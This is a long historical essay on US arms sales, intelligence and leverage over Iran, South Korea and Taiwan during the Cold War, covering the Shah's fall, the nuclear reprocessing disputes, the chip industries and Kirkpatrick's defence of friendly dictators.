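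Mantel and Kemp (1976), in *U.S. military sales to Iran*, a staff report for a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, concluded that for the next five to ten years Iran could not fight a war with its advanced weapons without day-to-day American support. They also thought that anti-American feeling could become a serious problem if the government changed. An editorial on the study, The Charleston Gazette's *Iran Doesn't Need Stockpile of Arms* (1976), put the number of American advisers and technicians at 24,000, up by 8,000 since 1972, and the forecast for 1980 at 60,000. The Harvard Crimson reported the forecast as 50,000, along with the Shah's reply that his own men could master the equipment. The Pentagon's figure for 1976 was only 17,000, perhaps because it left out families or some contractors. By 1978, common estimates put the total number of Americans living in Iran at around 45,000.

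This dependence appeared to give the United States leverage, because withdrawing the American technicians would have crippled the Iranian air force. The United States never tried to use that leverage. The technicians were also a liability, because the presence of so many foreigners, often better paid than the Iranians beside them, made the army look as if it belonged to the United States. Mansur writes that American advisers often ended up running and repairing the equipment they had come to teach Iranians to use.

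Arms spending also weakened the regime. In a January 1977 memorandum, the CIA concluded that this spending was drawing skilled workers out of the rest of the economy, clogging the ports and contributing heavily to 20 per cent inflation. The agency nevertheless predicted no serious political problem for the Shah.

### Why Washington missed the collapse

Protests began in the religious city of Qom in January 1978 and spread through the year. In September, troops fired on a crowd in Tehran. By the end of October, strikes had cut oil production to a quarter of its normal level. The Shah appointed a military government on 6 November and left Iran on 16 January 1979. Khomeini returned on 1 February, and the monarchy fell ten days later.

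According to Open Briefing, the CIA judged as late as August 1978 that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. The following month, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah would likely stay in power for another ten years.

The CIA asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how governments misread one another, to find out what had gone wrong. Devlin and Jervis (1979), in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, traced the failure mainly to two beliefs that almost everyone shared: that the Shah would use overwhelming force if his throne was really in danger, and that the opposition, which ranged from clerics to Marxist students, would split. Hardly any evidence could count against either belief until it was too late. Each time the Shah held back, analysts took his restraint as a sign that the trouble was not yet serious, and the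 opposition's unity never ruled out a later split. Throughout the period, the CIA's analysts wrote no paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown.

They also had little information that might have changed their minds. The United States had largely accepted the Shah's demand that its intelligence officers stay away from his opponents. Byrne suggests he made this demand because he remembered the CIA's part in coups such as the one that restored him to power. Americans relied heavily for news of dissent on his court and on SAVAK, the secret police that the CIA had helped set up in 1957. SAVAK was a poor source on what Iranians thought because it frightened them into silence. The CIA did not know what Khomeini was telling Iranians on cassette tapes, or how widely the tapes had spread. Iranians inside and outside the government told the embassy that Khomeini's followers were mostly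 communists in disguise.

More meetings with opposition leaders would have helped less than critics tend to assume. The leaders could only guess how many people would follow them, and the Tabriz riots of February 1978 surprised the secular National Front as much as anyone. Devlin and Jervis thought the lack of contact with ordinary Iranians, such as shopkeepers, oil workers and the urban poor, was a more serious gap. American consuls in the provinces were gloomier than embassy staff in Tehran, possibly because they met a wider range of people in their routine work.

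Some warnings did reach Washington. The House Intelligence subcommittee found that an intelligence summary of 29 January 1978 had described the Shah's Islamic opponents as stronger than at any time since 1963. A CIA paper that August suggested that change was coming soon, according to a note in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*. According to a State Department draft from late September, less than four months before the Shah fell, there was no immediate danger, but it was doubtful whether he could last another 18 to 24 months.

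Accounts differ on how far policy shaped the analysis. Mansur says that from the Nixon years onwards officials learned that the White House wanted no bad news about the Shah. *Policy Perception and Misperception* questions the story that reached the press in November 1978, which blamed the CIA rather than President Carter's policy of supporting the Shah. Devlin and Jervis found no sign that analysts had bent their judgments to suit policy, and they note that the State Department's intelligence bureau, which was closer to the policymakers, had more doubts than the CIA. Their finding is persuasive for 1978, but they looked only at what analysts did with the information they had. Collecting intelligence on Iran's domestic politics had been a low priority for years, partly because of policy, since a government that had already decided to rely on the Shah had little reason to look for evidence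 against doing so.

### The listening posts and their Chinese replacements

The most urgent loss was the CIA's two listening posts in northern Iran, which monitored Soviet missile tests. According to The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*, the agency set up the first in the late 1950s at the Shah's hunting palace near the Caspian Sea. The second opened in 1964 on a mountaintop further east, about 1,000 kilometres from the Soviet launch site at Tyuratam and much closer than the American stations in Turkey.

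During a test, a missile transmits measurements of its own performance, called telemetry. A listener who can work out which channel measures what can estimate the missile's thrust, fuel, range and accuracy. Other American stations could intercept some of this telemetry. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) describes one on Shemya Island, Alaska, that covered the end of the flight, when missiles came down on the Kamchatka peninsula. The Iranian posts were valuable because they could follow a missile soon after launch, while it was still low.

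Those early minutes mattered for SALT II, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979. The treaty allowed each side only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing type by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or certain other features. That summer, Time's *Spies in the Sky* explained that the posts, working with satellites, had helped to measure such features. The treaty also banned encrypting telemetry when this would impede verification, but the ban helped only a country that could still receive the signals.

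The administration played down the damage. In April, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears*, it released secret data showing that it had just tracked a large Soviet missile from Tyuratam to Kamchatka without the Iranian posts. This proved that the United States could still detect a test, but measuring a 5 per cent change in a missile's dimensions is harder. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that it would take about a year to recover enough capability to verify the treaty, while the CIA's director reportedly told senators that full replacement would take until 1984. Joseph Biden, then a senator from Delaware, expected verification to decide the Senate vote. The loss of the posts had strengthened the treaty's opponents, but the Senate never voted, because Carter asked it to set the treaty aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

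The replacement came from China, a communist dictatorship. American officials had raised the idea of joint listening posts with its leader, Deng Xiaoping, around the time of his visit to Washington in early 1979, and he agreed on condition of secrecy. By 1981 two stations were operating, at Korla and Qitai in the western region of Xinjiang. The CIA provided the equipment, Chinese technicians ran it, and the two governments shared the results. The stations were well placed to observe the Soviet missile-defence range at Sary Shagan, but they were roughly twice as far from Tyuratam as the second Iranian post, so they only partly filled the gap.

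The United States and China had no alliance, and Washington still saw China as a rival in much of Asia. They cooperated because both feared the Soviet Union, and the arrangement did not require Washington to arm China's leaders nearly as heavily as it armed the Shah. But it took about two years to set up and depended on a split between Moscow and Beijing that nobody in Washington could have counted on when the CIA intervened in Iran.

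### Orders, oil and the embassy

At the beginning of 1979, Iran had $12.6 billion of American arms on order. Congress's audit office, GAO (1979), reported that cancellations and reductions had removed $10.6 billion of this by July. The last government the Shah appointed made the biggest cut, $6.6 billion, on 3 February, eight days before it fell. Khomeini's government cancelled another $1.1 billion in April, including two destroyers. Pentagon reductions and accounting corrections made up most of the rest of the $10.6 billion.

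American taxpayers faced some of the risk, because the Pentagon had signed contracts with manufacturers on Iran's behalf and had not always collected enough from Iran to cover the cost of ending them. It kept paying the manufacturers from Iran's deposits, which shrank from about $640 million in early February to $112 million at the end of June. Undelivered weapons were still the easiest part of the relationship to unwind, because the supplier had them and found other buyers for most of them. The US Navy took the destroyers, and Israel received F-16s earlier than it had expected. The dispute over Iran's deposits lasted until 2016, when the United States returned $400 million with $1.3 billion in interest.

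According to Mansur, before the strikes Iran exported about 5.5 million barrels of oil a day and supplied roughly 9 per cent of American imports. It was also a key supplier to Israel and Japan. Other producers made up much of the shortfall, but panic buying helped to more than double the world price by 1980. The Shah had supplied the Americans steadily, though never cheaply, including in 1973, when Iran did not join the Arab producers' embargo.

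The longest-lasting consequence has been hostility between Iran and the United States. In October 1979 Carter let the Shah into the United States for cancer treatment. Many Iranians remembered the 1953 coup and suspected another plot to restore him. On 4 November students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days. Washington has had no embassy there since, and the two countries went to war in 2026.

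The Shah's fall did not bring Iran into the Soviet bloc, however. Khomeini's government denounced Moscow as well as Washington and in 1983 crushed the Tudeh, Iran's communist party. Keeping Iran out of the Soviet bloc had been a central reason for backing the Shah. Its continued independence from Moscow suggests that by the 1970s Washington was giving up a great deal for something that Iranian nationalism and religion would have provided anyway. The Shah's rule may still have been necessary earlier, since the Tudeh was far stronger in the early 1950s and Soviet troops had stayed in northern Iran until 1946.

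### The F-14 and its spare parts

Iran received 79 of its 80 F-14s before the revolution, and the United States kept the last one. The F-14 was the most advanced interceptor in the American navy, and its Phoenix missile could hit targets more than 150 kilometres away. Iran had ordered 714 of these missiles but received fewer than 300 before the new government broke with the United States. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would learn the missile's secrets from Iran, and whether it did is still disputed.

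The United States could not recover the aircraft, but it could stop maintaining them. Flying wears out a fighter's tyres, seals, engine parts and electronics more than use wears out a computer chip, and only American companies made most of the parts the F-14 needed. Carter cut off military supplies after the embassy seizure, so Iran was without American support when Iraq invaded in September 1980 and it needed its air force most.

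Iran kept some aircraft flying with parts stripped from others or bought on the black market. Western wartime estimates often put the number of flyable F-14s below 20, and sometimes below 10. These were probably too low, at least at times, since about 25 took part in a flypast over Tehran in February 1985. Historians who interviewed Iranian crews credit the F-14 with shooting down about 160 Iraqi aircraft. Few of these claims can be checked, but Iraqi pilots clearly learned to avoid the F-14.

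The embargo gave the United States little influence over Iranian policy. In October 1980 Carter publicly offered to release military equipment that Iran had already paid for if Iran freed the embassy hostages. Iran freed them three months later in a settlement over frozen assets and received no arms. In 1985 and 1986 President Ronald Reagan's officials broke the embargo by secretly selling Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for air-defence missiles. They hoped that Tehran would use its influence over militants in Lebanon to free other American captives. GAO's *Iran Arms Sales* (1987) shows that the Pentagon bypassed its normal reviews to pass weapons to the CIA for shipment and undercharged the agency by $2.1 million.

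Iran learned to make some components and built its own missile, which closely resembled the Phoenix. The US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, and Congress banned the sale of their parts in 2008 because surplus parts had been reaching Iranian buyers. In the 2010s, defence yearbooks still listed a little over 40 Iranian F-14s. Outside estimates of how many could fly at one time ranged from about ten to thirty. Israel destroyed at least two on the ground in June 2025.

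Control over spare parts helped shrink the fleet by nearly half and kept many of the remaining aircraft from flying regularly, but this took decades and never grounded them all. The embargo was more useful for limiting damage than as a threat.

### Twenty-five years of benefits

Defenders of the partnership can fairly reply that no alliance lasts forever, and that the collapse of this one in 1979 did not cancel the benefits it had brought since 1953. The United States gathered two decades of data on Soviet missiles, which it kept after the revolution. In 1973 Iran continued to sell oil to countries under the Arab oil embargo, and after Britain left the Gulf, Iran policed much of the region with weapons it had bought.

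The reply is strongest for benefits that the United States used as they arrived, such as intelligence and oil. It is much weaker for the arsenal, which was meant for a later war or Gulf crisis and was still mostly new when it changed hands. The intelligence also came before the big arms deals. The CIA had opened both listening posts by 1964 and ran them for years while American officials were still limiting what the Shah could buy. When he turned to Moscow for some military equipment in 1967, the posts stayed open. Officials who warned in 1972 that a refusal would reduce American influence may have been right that it would anger him, but given the record of the 1960s, they had little reason to think he would close the posts.

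Devlin and Jervis partly support the defenders on whether the Shah's fall could have been foreseen. They found no published article in which an academic or journalist expected him to fall by early 1979, and they thought nobody at the CIA could have been expected to see how grave the danger was much before September 1978. Takeyh quotes Stansfield Turner, then the CIA's director, admitting that the agency had not foreseen how a 78-year-old cleric who had been in exile for 15 years would unite the opposition.

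But even without predicting Khomeini, U.S. officials could have seen that their country's whole position in Iran depended on the Shah's health and authority. Proxmire saw it ten months before the Shah left, and Mantel and Kemp had raised the possibility of a change of government in 1976. None of them claimed to know when or how it would happen. They asked what the United States would have left in Iran if it did, a question officials could have considered in 1972, before they agreed to sell the F-14.

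## How far the United States could restrain its dependents: South Korea and Taiwan

Nixon gave up most of his leverage over the Shah before asking for anything. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, American officials worried that their allies might use American weapons to start a war, so from the early 1950s they rationed arms, fuel and ammunition.

A patron has little leverage if its partner has another supplier or thinks the patron is bluffing. In Asia, the United States wanted leverage mainly to avoid entrapment in its allies' wars. Weaker allies usually fear instead that their patron will abandon them. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain that stronger allies worry more about entrapment because they need less help and have less at stake in their partners' disputes. Each fear worsens the other, because a patron that keeps its distance to avoid entrapment gives its partner a reason to arm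 itself.

### Cha's powerplay argument

The United States built one large alliance in Europe but made separate pacts with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. The political scientist Victor Cha (2009), in *Powerplay*, argues that it did so partly to control its allies. He defines a powerplay as an unequal alliance designed to give the stronger party maximum control over the weaker one's actions. The United States meant the pacts both to contain communism and to restrain anticommunist dictators who might start a war to strengthen their position at home.

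Cha's first premise is that these rulers were dangerous. Syngman Rhee in Seoul talked openly of marching north to reunify Korea, and Chiang Kai-shek in Taipei wanted to retake mainland China, which he had lost to the communists in 1949. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Powerplay* (2016), Cha says Eisenhower worried aloud that Chiang wanted to pull the United States into a nuclear war with China. The main objection is that neither ruler could have fought such a war without American supplies, and both had something to gain by sounding reckless, because Washington would pay them to behave. Japan also doesn't fit the argument, since its post-war leaders had no such expansionist designs, as FPRI's *Doubling Down on Asia* (2018) points out. Cha replies that Washington wanted control over Japan because Japan was the only potential great power in the region. That may be true, but it makes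 his theory a looser one about American control rather than one about reckless dictators.

The second premise is that Washington could not abandon its allies. Under the domino theory, the belief that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours, it would have had to rescue even an ally that had caused its own trouble. This should have weakened its control over them, because it could not credibly threaten to leave. Cha argues that it could adjust aid instead. Eisenhower, for instance, held up a shipment of planes until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas who were raiding China from Burma.

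Finally, Cha assumes that control works best in bilateral alliances. Washington did show little interest when Rhee, Chiang and the Philippine president proposed an Asian version of NATO. But by Cha's own account, Australia, New Zealand and Japan all turned down an American idea for a grouping of maritime states, so the United States was not alone in preferring separate pacts. A multilateral treaty also did not rule out bilateral pressure, since Washington cut off arms supplies to Greece and Turkey even though both belonged to NATO.

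Cha himself says the attempts at control had mixed success. The Asian Review of Books review of *Powerplay* values his history more than his theoretical model, which seems right. The archives show that American officials wanted to restrain these rulers, but not that this was the main reason the alliances took the form they did.

### Rhee and the march north

Rhee got his defence treaty by obstructing American efforts to end the Korean War. In June 1953, when an armistice was close, he opened prison camps and let about 25,000 North Korean prisoners escape, hoping to wreck the talks. American commanders had a contingency plan to remove him, but the United States instead promised him the treaty, economic aid and a larger army. In return, he agreed not to obstruct the armistice, though he never signed it.

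The Americans then limited the risks they took on with the treaty. The Senate recorded its understanding that the United States had to help only against an external attack, and only on territory that it recognised as lawfully under South Korean control. The United States would therefore not have had to help if South Korea invaded the North. In a separate agreement that took effect with the treaty in November 1954, Rhee left his forces under the operational control of the United Nations Command, led by an American general, in return for up to $700 million in aid for the coming year.

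Rhee kept talking about marching north until student protests brought him down in 1960, but he never marched. This is the best case for Cha's argument, though it is hard to know whether Rhee would have tried without the restraints. American control also didn't prevent a coup, a limit that mattered a great deal to Koreans. In May 1961 Park Chung-hee used about 3,600 troops to seize power in Seoul. The American commander objected but couldn't stop them.

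### The offshore islands

When Chiang retreated to Taiwan, his forces kept several groups of small islands close to the Chinese coast, including Quemoy and Matsu. The islands were useful for raids and for blockading mainland ports, and they let him claim that he was still fighting the civil war. They added little to the defence of Taiwan, which was more than 150 kilometres away.

Chinese artillery began shelling Quemoy in September 1954, while Washington and Taipei were discussing a defence treaty. The treaty they signed that December covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, and extended to other territory only if both governments agreed. In an exchange of notes eight days later, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and Foreign Minister George Yeh added two restrictions. First, both governments had to agree to any use of force from territory under Chiang's control, except for emergency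 action that was clearly self-defence. Second, Chiang needed Washington's agreement to move forces the two countries had built up together away from Taiwan and the Pescadores if doing so would substantially weaken the islands' defence.

The notes gave the United States a veto over an invasion of the mainland but did much less to prevent a crisis over the islands. In January 1955 Chinese forces captured one of the northernmost islands, and the US Navy helped Chiang evacuate the neighbouring Dachens. Congress authorised Eisenhower to defend Taiwan and "related positions", without saying which. In April two American envoys tried to persuade Chiang to give up Quemoy and Matsu in exchange for a naval blockade of part of the Chinese coast, but he refused. The crisis faded after China offered to negotiate.

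By 1958 Chiang had put roughly 100,000 men on the islands, about a third of his army. Losing them would have endangered Taiwan, or at least its morale, so Washington now had a reason to defend places the treaty did not name. When the shelling resumed on 23 August, the US Navy escorted supply ships towards Quemoy, and American planners considered using nuclear weapons against Chinese airfields. In October Dulles flew to Taipei and got Chiang to declare that he would not rely mainly on force to recover the mainland, but Chiang kept the islands.

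American leverage was enough to keep Chiang from launching a major invasion, and President Kennedy turned him down when he asked for support for one in 1962. But it was not enough to make him retreat from exposed positions. A partner can entrap its patron by holding such a position and waiting for the enemy to attack it. China started both bombardments, so Chiang could claim self-defence, which the notes allowed as an exception.

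### Korean troops in Vietnam and Nixon's withdrawal

Both partners gave the United States substantial help. Taiwanese pilots flew American U-2 spy planes over China in the 1960s, and Chinese missiles shot down five of the planes. South Korea sent combat troops to Vietnam from 1965. By 1973 about 320,000 of its soldiers had served there, with around 50,000 at the peak, and about 5,000 had died. No other American ally sent nearly as many troops, and by late 1972 South Korea had more troops in the country than the United States did.

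The United States equipped South Korea's force in Vietnam and paid the soldiers' overseas allowances. In 1966 it also promised new equipment for the army at home, contracts for Korean companies and more development loans. Estimates of South Korea's earnings from the war run to about $1 billion, a large sum for a country that had exported only $175 million of goods in 1965. In 2023 a court in Seoul ordered the South Korean government to compensate a woman who had survived a massacre of Vietnamese civilians by South Korean marines in 1968.

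Park expected loyalty in return. In 1970, with almost 50,000 South Koreans still in Vietnam, Nixon decided to withdraw an American division of 20,000 men from Korea, leaving 43,000. Park objected strongly and was promised $1.5 billion in military modernisation, but Nixon did not reverse the decision. The decision helped convince Park that the Americans might abandon him for the sake of wider interests, according to *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Park began a secret nuclear weapons programme, known as Project 890.

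### The French reprocessing plant

A bomb programme needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can be separated from used reactor fuel by a chemical treatment called reprocessing. Under a 1956 agreement, South Korea could not reprocess American fuel without American consent, so Park's government looked for another supplier. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) traces how the government approached American and Japanese companies in January 1972, met opposition from Washington, and turned to France that May. In April 1975 the government signed a contract with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a pilot reprocessing plant.

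In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported only a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted nuclear weapons. By November an alert report for Kissinger stated that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. American intelligence at first thought South Korea could have a bomb by 1980, and later said within ten years. Park told The Washington Post in June 1975 that his country would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost American nuclear protection. He may have meant this as a threat, a bargaining position, or both.

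In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff warned that North Korea would press its own allies for a similar capability. France did not seem to be an obstacle. According to Burr, a French official had told the Americans that France would not object to cancellation of the reprocessing plant if the French company recovered its termination costs. But in a memorandum that Burr reproduces, Lodal and Elliott observed that even if Washington stopped the plant, "the basic incentives for ROK [Republic of Korea] nuclear weapons development will remain."

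Late that summer, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korea to cancel the plant. He warned that Congress would otherwise reject an American loan for South Korea's second nuclear power reactor, Kori-2. The Koreans said that the plant was for study, and asked why Washington objected to theirs when Japan was buying a much bigger one. Sneider answered that Japan did not border a hostile army. In October, American officials told the Korean ambassador that the pilot plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the Nagasaki type. The Korean ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating", but later that month his government again refused to cancel the plant.

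In *Korean Reprocessing*, Habib and Lord (1975) set out for Kissinger what the United States should threaten next. It would withdraw the request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2 and warn that future nuclear cooperation was in danger, but it would not cut off fuel for reactors already under contract or threaten the security relationship. Habib and Lord thought the Koreans were partly bluffing, and that the Koreans thought the same of the Americans. They also recognised that the United States would have less leverage if South Korea could buy reactors from someone else.

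Kissinger approved stronger pressure. In a December telegram, the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), he told Sneider to take the matter to Park himself if necessary. South Korea should agree to cancel before Washington discussed details of further help with civilian nuclear energy, though Kissinger was willing to give Park something in return so that he could save face. Habib and Lord had also wanted Sneider to keep saying that cancellation was important to relations as a whole. With 40,000 American troops on its soil, South Korea would almost certainly have taken this to include the security relationship.

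South Korea was meanwhile losing its alternatives. Canada, which had sold India the reactor behind its 1974 nuclear test, would sell South Korea a power reactor only if it cancelled the French plant. According to a cable that the State Department (1976) passed on to Ottawa, Deputy Prime Minister Nam Duck-woo told Sneider in mid-January 1976 that his government had come a "long way" towards reversing its position, but he worried that it would miss Canada's deadline of 26 January. French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was delaying approval of the contract. He wanted American help with France's missiles, but he didn't want to cancel the sale himself and anger Gaullists who favoured nuclear exports.

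South Korea cancelled the plant that month. According to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow". Choi and Lee give more weight to France than most accounts do, arguing that Park gave way once he saw that Giscard would not honour the contract. The timing fits their argument, since Park had resisted the American threat to the loan for months while he still had a French supplier, then conceded within weeks of learning that he might lose it.

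The United States only partly stopped Park's nuclear weapons programme. Park gave up the plant, but a CIA report from 1978, described in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, found that he suspended the wider programme only in December 1976, and that some of the work continued after that. President Carter gave him a new reason to pursue the programme in 1977 by announcing that he would withdraw all American ground combat troops from Korea. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979, after new intelligence showed that North Korea's army was larger than he had thought. Making nuclear fuel is still an issue between the two governments. *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta 2026) describes pressure to expand their current nuclear agreement, which took effect in 2015.

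### Taiwan's promises

Taiwan's programme began after China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. By 1972 the CIA believed that Taiwan wanted the ability to make a bomb, but doubted that it would risk losing American support by testing or stockpiling one. Canada had sold Taiwan a research reactor that could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, the same model that India used.

*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) documents three confrontations in three years. In September 1976 the United States insisted that Taiwan not reprocess spent nuclear fuel, and Chiang Ching-kuo, the premier and Chiang Kai-shek's son, agreed. Within months American officials learned that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was discussing reprocessing technology with a Dutch company.

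An American team inspected the institute in January 1977. Soon afterwards someone, probably an international inspector, reported an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. Washington, no longer satisfied with a promise, demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor temporarily, hand over its plutonium, stop all work on enrichment and reprocessing, and drop any activity that the Americans judged useful for a bomb. Chiang accepted. Taiwan closed the laboratory that could have separated plutonium and told most of the institute's staff that the reactor was down for routine maintenance.

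In the summer of 1978 another team found signs of secret uranium enrichment at a military research institute. Chiang was angrier than the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, had ever seen him, and complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate." But he gave a still broader assurance. Burr thinks authoritarian rule made it easier for Chiang to comply, because he did not have to consider public opinion.

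That December Carter announced that he would recognise the communist government in Beijing and end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Unger woke Chiang in the middle of the night to tell him a few hours before the announcement. The United States gave the year's notice that the treaty required, so it broke no formal commitment. Taiwan still lost its guarantee because the United States had found a more useful partner against the Soviet Union. Congress partly made up for this loss in 1979 with the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for the sale of defensive arms but does not oblige the United States to fight. Soon after Carter's announcement, a senior official in Taipei argued at a defence symposium that Taiwan need not strictly keep its nuclear promise "and suffer".

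Taiwan continued its nuclear research while the United States spied on it. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the nuclear institute's deputy director, had become a CIA informant in 1984. Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, reports that he met an American officer every few months in safe houses around Taipei and photographed sensitive documents. In January 1988 the CIA took him and his family to the United States. Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and the Reagan administration confronted his successor, Lee Teng-hui, with evidence that Taiwan could not plausibly deny. American specialists dismantled a plutonium separation plant and oversaw the removal of heavy water and used fuel, and Taiwan shut down the research reactor.

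Although the treaty had ended eight years earlier, Washington could still press Taiwan because the island had few other sources of arms and got about half its electricity from nuclear plants that depended on American cooperation. People disagree about whether the Taiwanese are better off without a bomb. Chang says he prevented a war, because Beijing had threatened to attack if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. The strategist Alexander Huang calls him a traitor who gave away a bargaining tool.

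### Why this pressure did not reach domestic rule

Park gave up a reprocessing plant but kept the 1972 constitution that had made him almost impossible to remove. Chiang Ching-kuo accepted foreign inspectors but kept Taiwan under martial law. Both men yielded on nuclear technology but not on political control, partly because of what they stood to lose in each case. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* finds that governments are most likely to give up such technology when they consider their relationship with the United States vital and believe that the technology threatens it. A bomb was insurance against losing American protection, so it made little sense to sacrifice that protection to get one. Free elections could have removed either ruler from office, and a reactor loan would not have made up for that.

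A nuclear programme is also easier to obstruct from outside than domestic repression. It needs equipment that few countries sell, and inspectors can check whether a reactor is running. Washington could cut off Park's other suppliers by pressing France and Canada, but he needed no foreign supplier to arrest his opponents.

But Washington also tried much less hard. In 1963, when Park planned to extend military rule for four years, the Kennedy administration held back economic aid, and he allowed an election, which he won. Washington seldom pushed that far again. The Ford administration had threatened to withhold Export-Import Bank credits over the French plant, and Washington could have used the same pressure over repression. Instead, Multinational Monitor (1982) reports, the bank's president went to Seoul to reassure the government just after troops killed protesters in Gwangju in 1980. The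 record is therefore better evidence of American priorities than of the limits of American leverage.

The nuclear cases may also overstate American leverage in general. In a separate commentary on Iran, Burr (2007) thought that Taiwan gave little reason to expect quick success there. Washington had needed three years of confrontation to restrain a government that relied on the United States for survival, and had to restrain it again ten years later.

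### How the chip industries began

While Washington was keeping reprocessing technology out of both countries, it let in much other technology. In 1965 President Johnson offered to help Park set up a research institute, partly to thank him for sending troops to Vietnam. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) opened the following year with American money and advice from Battelle, an American research organisation. It recruited Korean scientists who had settled abroad, paying them much more than university professors earned at home. Such an institute cannot easily control what the scientists it trains and attracts work on next. KIST's first president, Choi Hyung-sup, later became science minister, and in 1975 he was one of the officials who defended the French reprocessing plant to Sneider.

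KIST did not create South Korea's chip industry. American companies had been assembling chips there since the mid-1960s, attracted by cheap labour. Samsung bought into a small Korean chipmaker in 1974 and entered the memory chip market in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron. Its chip business lost money for years and survived on profits from Samsung's other businesses and on credit the government steered towards favoured industries. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan also helped Samsung by raising memory chip prices, though Washington had meant it to help American producers.

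In Taiwan the government took the lead. In 1976 its Industrial Technology Research Institute paid RCA, an American electronics company, about $3.5 million for a licence to its chip technology and for training. A few dozen Taiwanese engineers went to RCA's plants to learn to design and make chips. The technology was several years behind the best, and RCA was losing interest in the business. Within a few years the institute's pilot plant was producing a higher share of working chips than RCA's plants had, and in 1980 the institute turned part of the project into a company, United Microelectronics.

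Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, founded the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987. He planned to make chips designed by other companies and sell none of his own, so that customers would not have to fear him as a competitor. The government put up nearly half the capital and pressed local businesses to invest. The Dutch company Philips took more than a quarter, while Intel and Texas Instruments declined. Cheung cites an estimate that TSMC now makes 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips.

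American support helped both industries a great deal. It kept the two countries out of communist control and paid for much of their early reconstruction. American universities and companies trained many of their engineers, and American customers bought their products. Without protection from invasion, probably no one would have built expensive factories within range of North Korean or Chinese forces.

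But other countries had similar support and did not build a Samsung or a TSMC. The Philippines had an American defence treaty, large American bases and, from the 1970s, chip assembly plants, but it remained mostly an assembler. The difference came from the South Korean and Taiwanese governments' decisions about education, credit and exports, and from companies that kept investing through years of losses. A formal alliance was not essential at every stage, since Taiwan founded TSMC more than seven years after its treaty with the United States had lapsed.

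## Whether inclusion helped these countries become democracies

South Korea and Taiwan began to open up politically in 1987. At the end of June the South Korean government agreed to let voters elect the president directly, and two weeks later Chiang Ching-kuo ended 38 years of martial law in Taiwan. By then Portugal, Spain and Greece had been holding free elections for about a decade. Turkey again had an elected government, under a constitution the generals had written. Iran was the only one of the seven partners where a new dictatorship had replaced the old one.

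Defenders of the alliances, including Garfinkle, give American policy some of the credit for these countries becoming democracies. Ties to the bloc could have hastened the end of a dictatorship or helped the democracy that replaced it survive, and each effect needs separate evidence. In Portugal, for example, NATO membership did not visibly loosen Salazar's rule, but it may have helped sustain democracy after the dictatorship ended.

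### Kirkpatrick's argument

The best-known case for tolerating friendly dictators came from Jeane Kirkpatrick (1979), in *Dictatorships & Double Standards*, an essay she published months after revolutions had overthrown the Shah and Anastasio Somoza, the ruler of Nicaragua. Kirkpatrick, a political scientist, accused President Carter of helping to bring down both men. Her argument has four premises:

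1. Democracy depends on habits and institutions that normally take "decades, if not centuries" to develop, so a country in crisis seldom has a democratic government ready to take over.
2. Traditional autocrats, such as kings and military strongmen, are less repressive than revolutionary ones. They tolerate poverty and brutality but leave most people's property, religion and family life alone, whereas communists try to remake the whole of society.
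3. Traditional autocracies sometimes turn into democracies, and no communist state had ever done so.
4. A traditional regime rests on personal loyalty to its ruler. If Washington pushes him to share power while insurgents are attacking, the army and the state fall apart and worse rulers take over.

She cited refugee numbers to support the claim about repression. One in nine Cubans had left since Fidel Castro took power, compared with about 35,000 people each from Argentina, Brazil and Chile. She cited Spain and Portugal to support the claim about reform, and she expected Taiwan and South Korea to liberalise before China and North Korea did.

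Kirkpatrick thought the United States could encourage gradual reform, provided that the autocratic government was not "fighting for its life against violent adversaries" at the time. She did not claim that American support makes autocracies liberalise, which in her account takes time, good leaders, favourable conditions and strong demand at home. So even if all four premises are true, they show only that backing a friendly dictator may do less lasting harm than undermining him.

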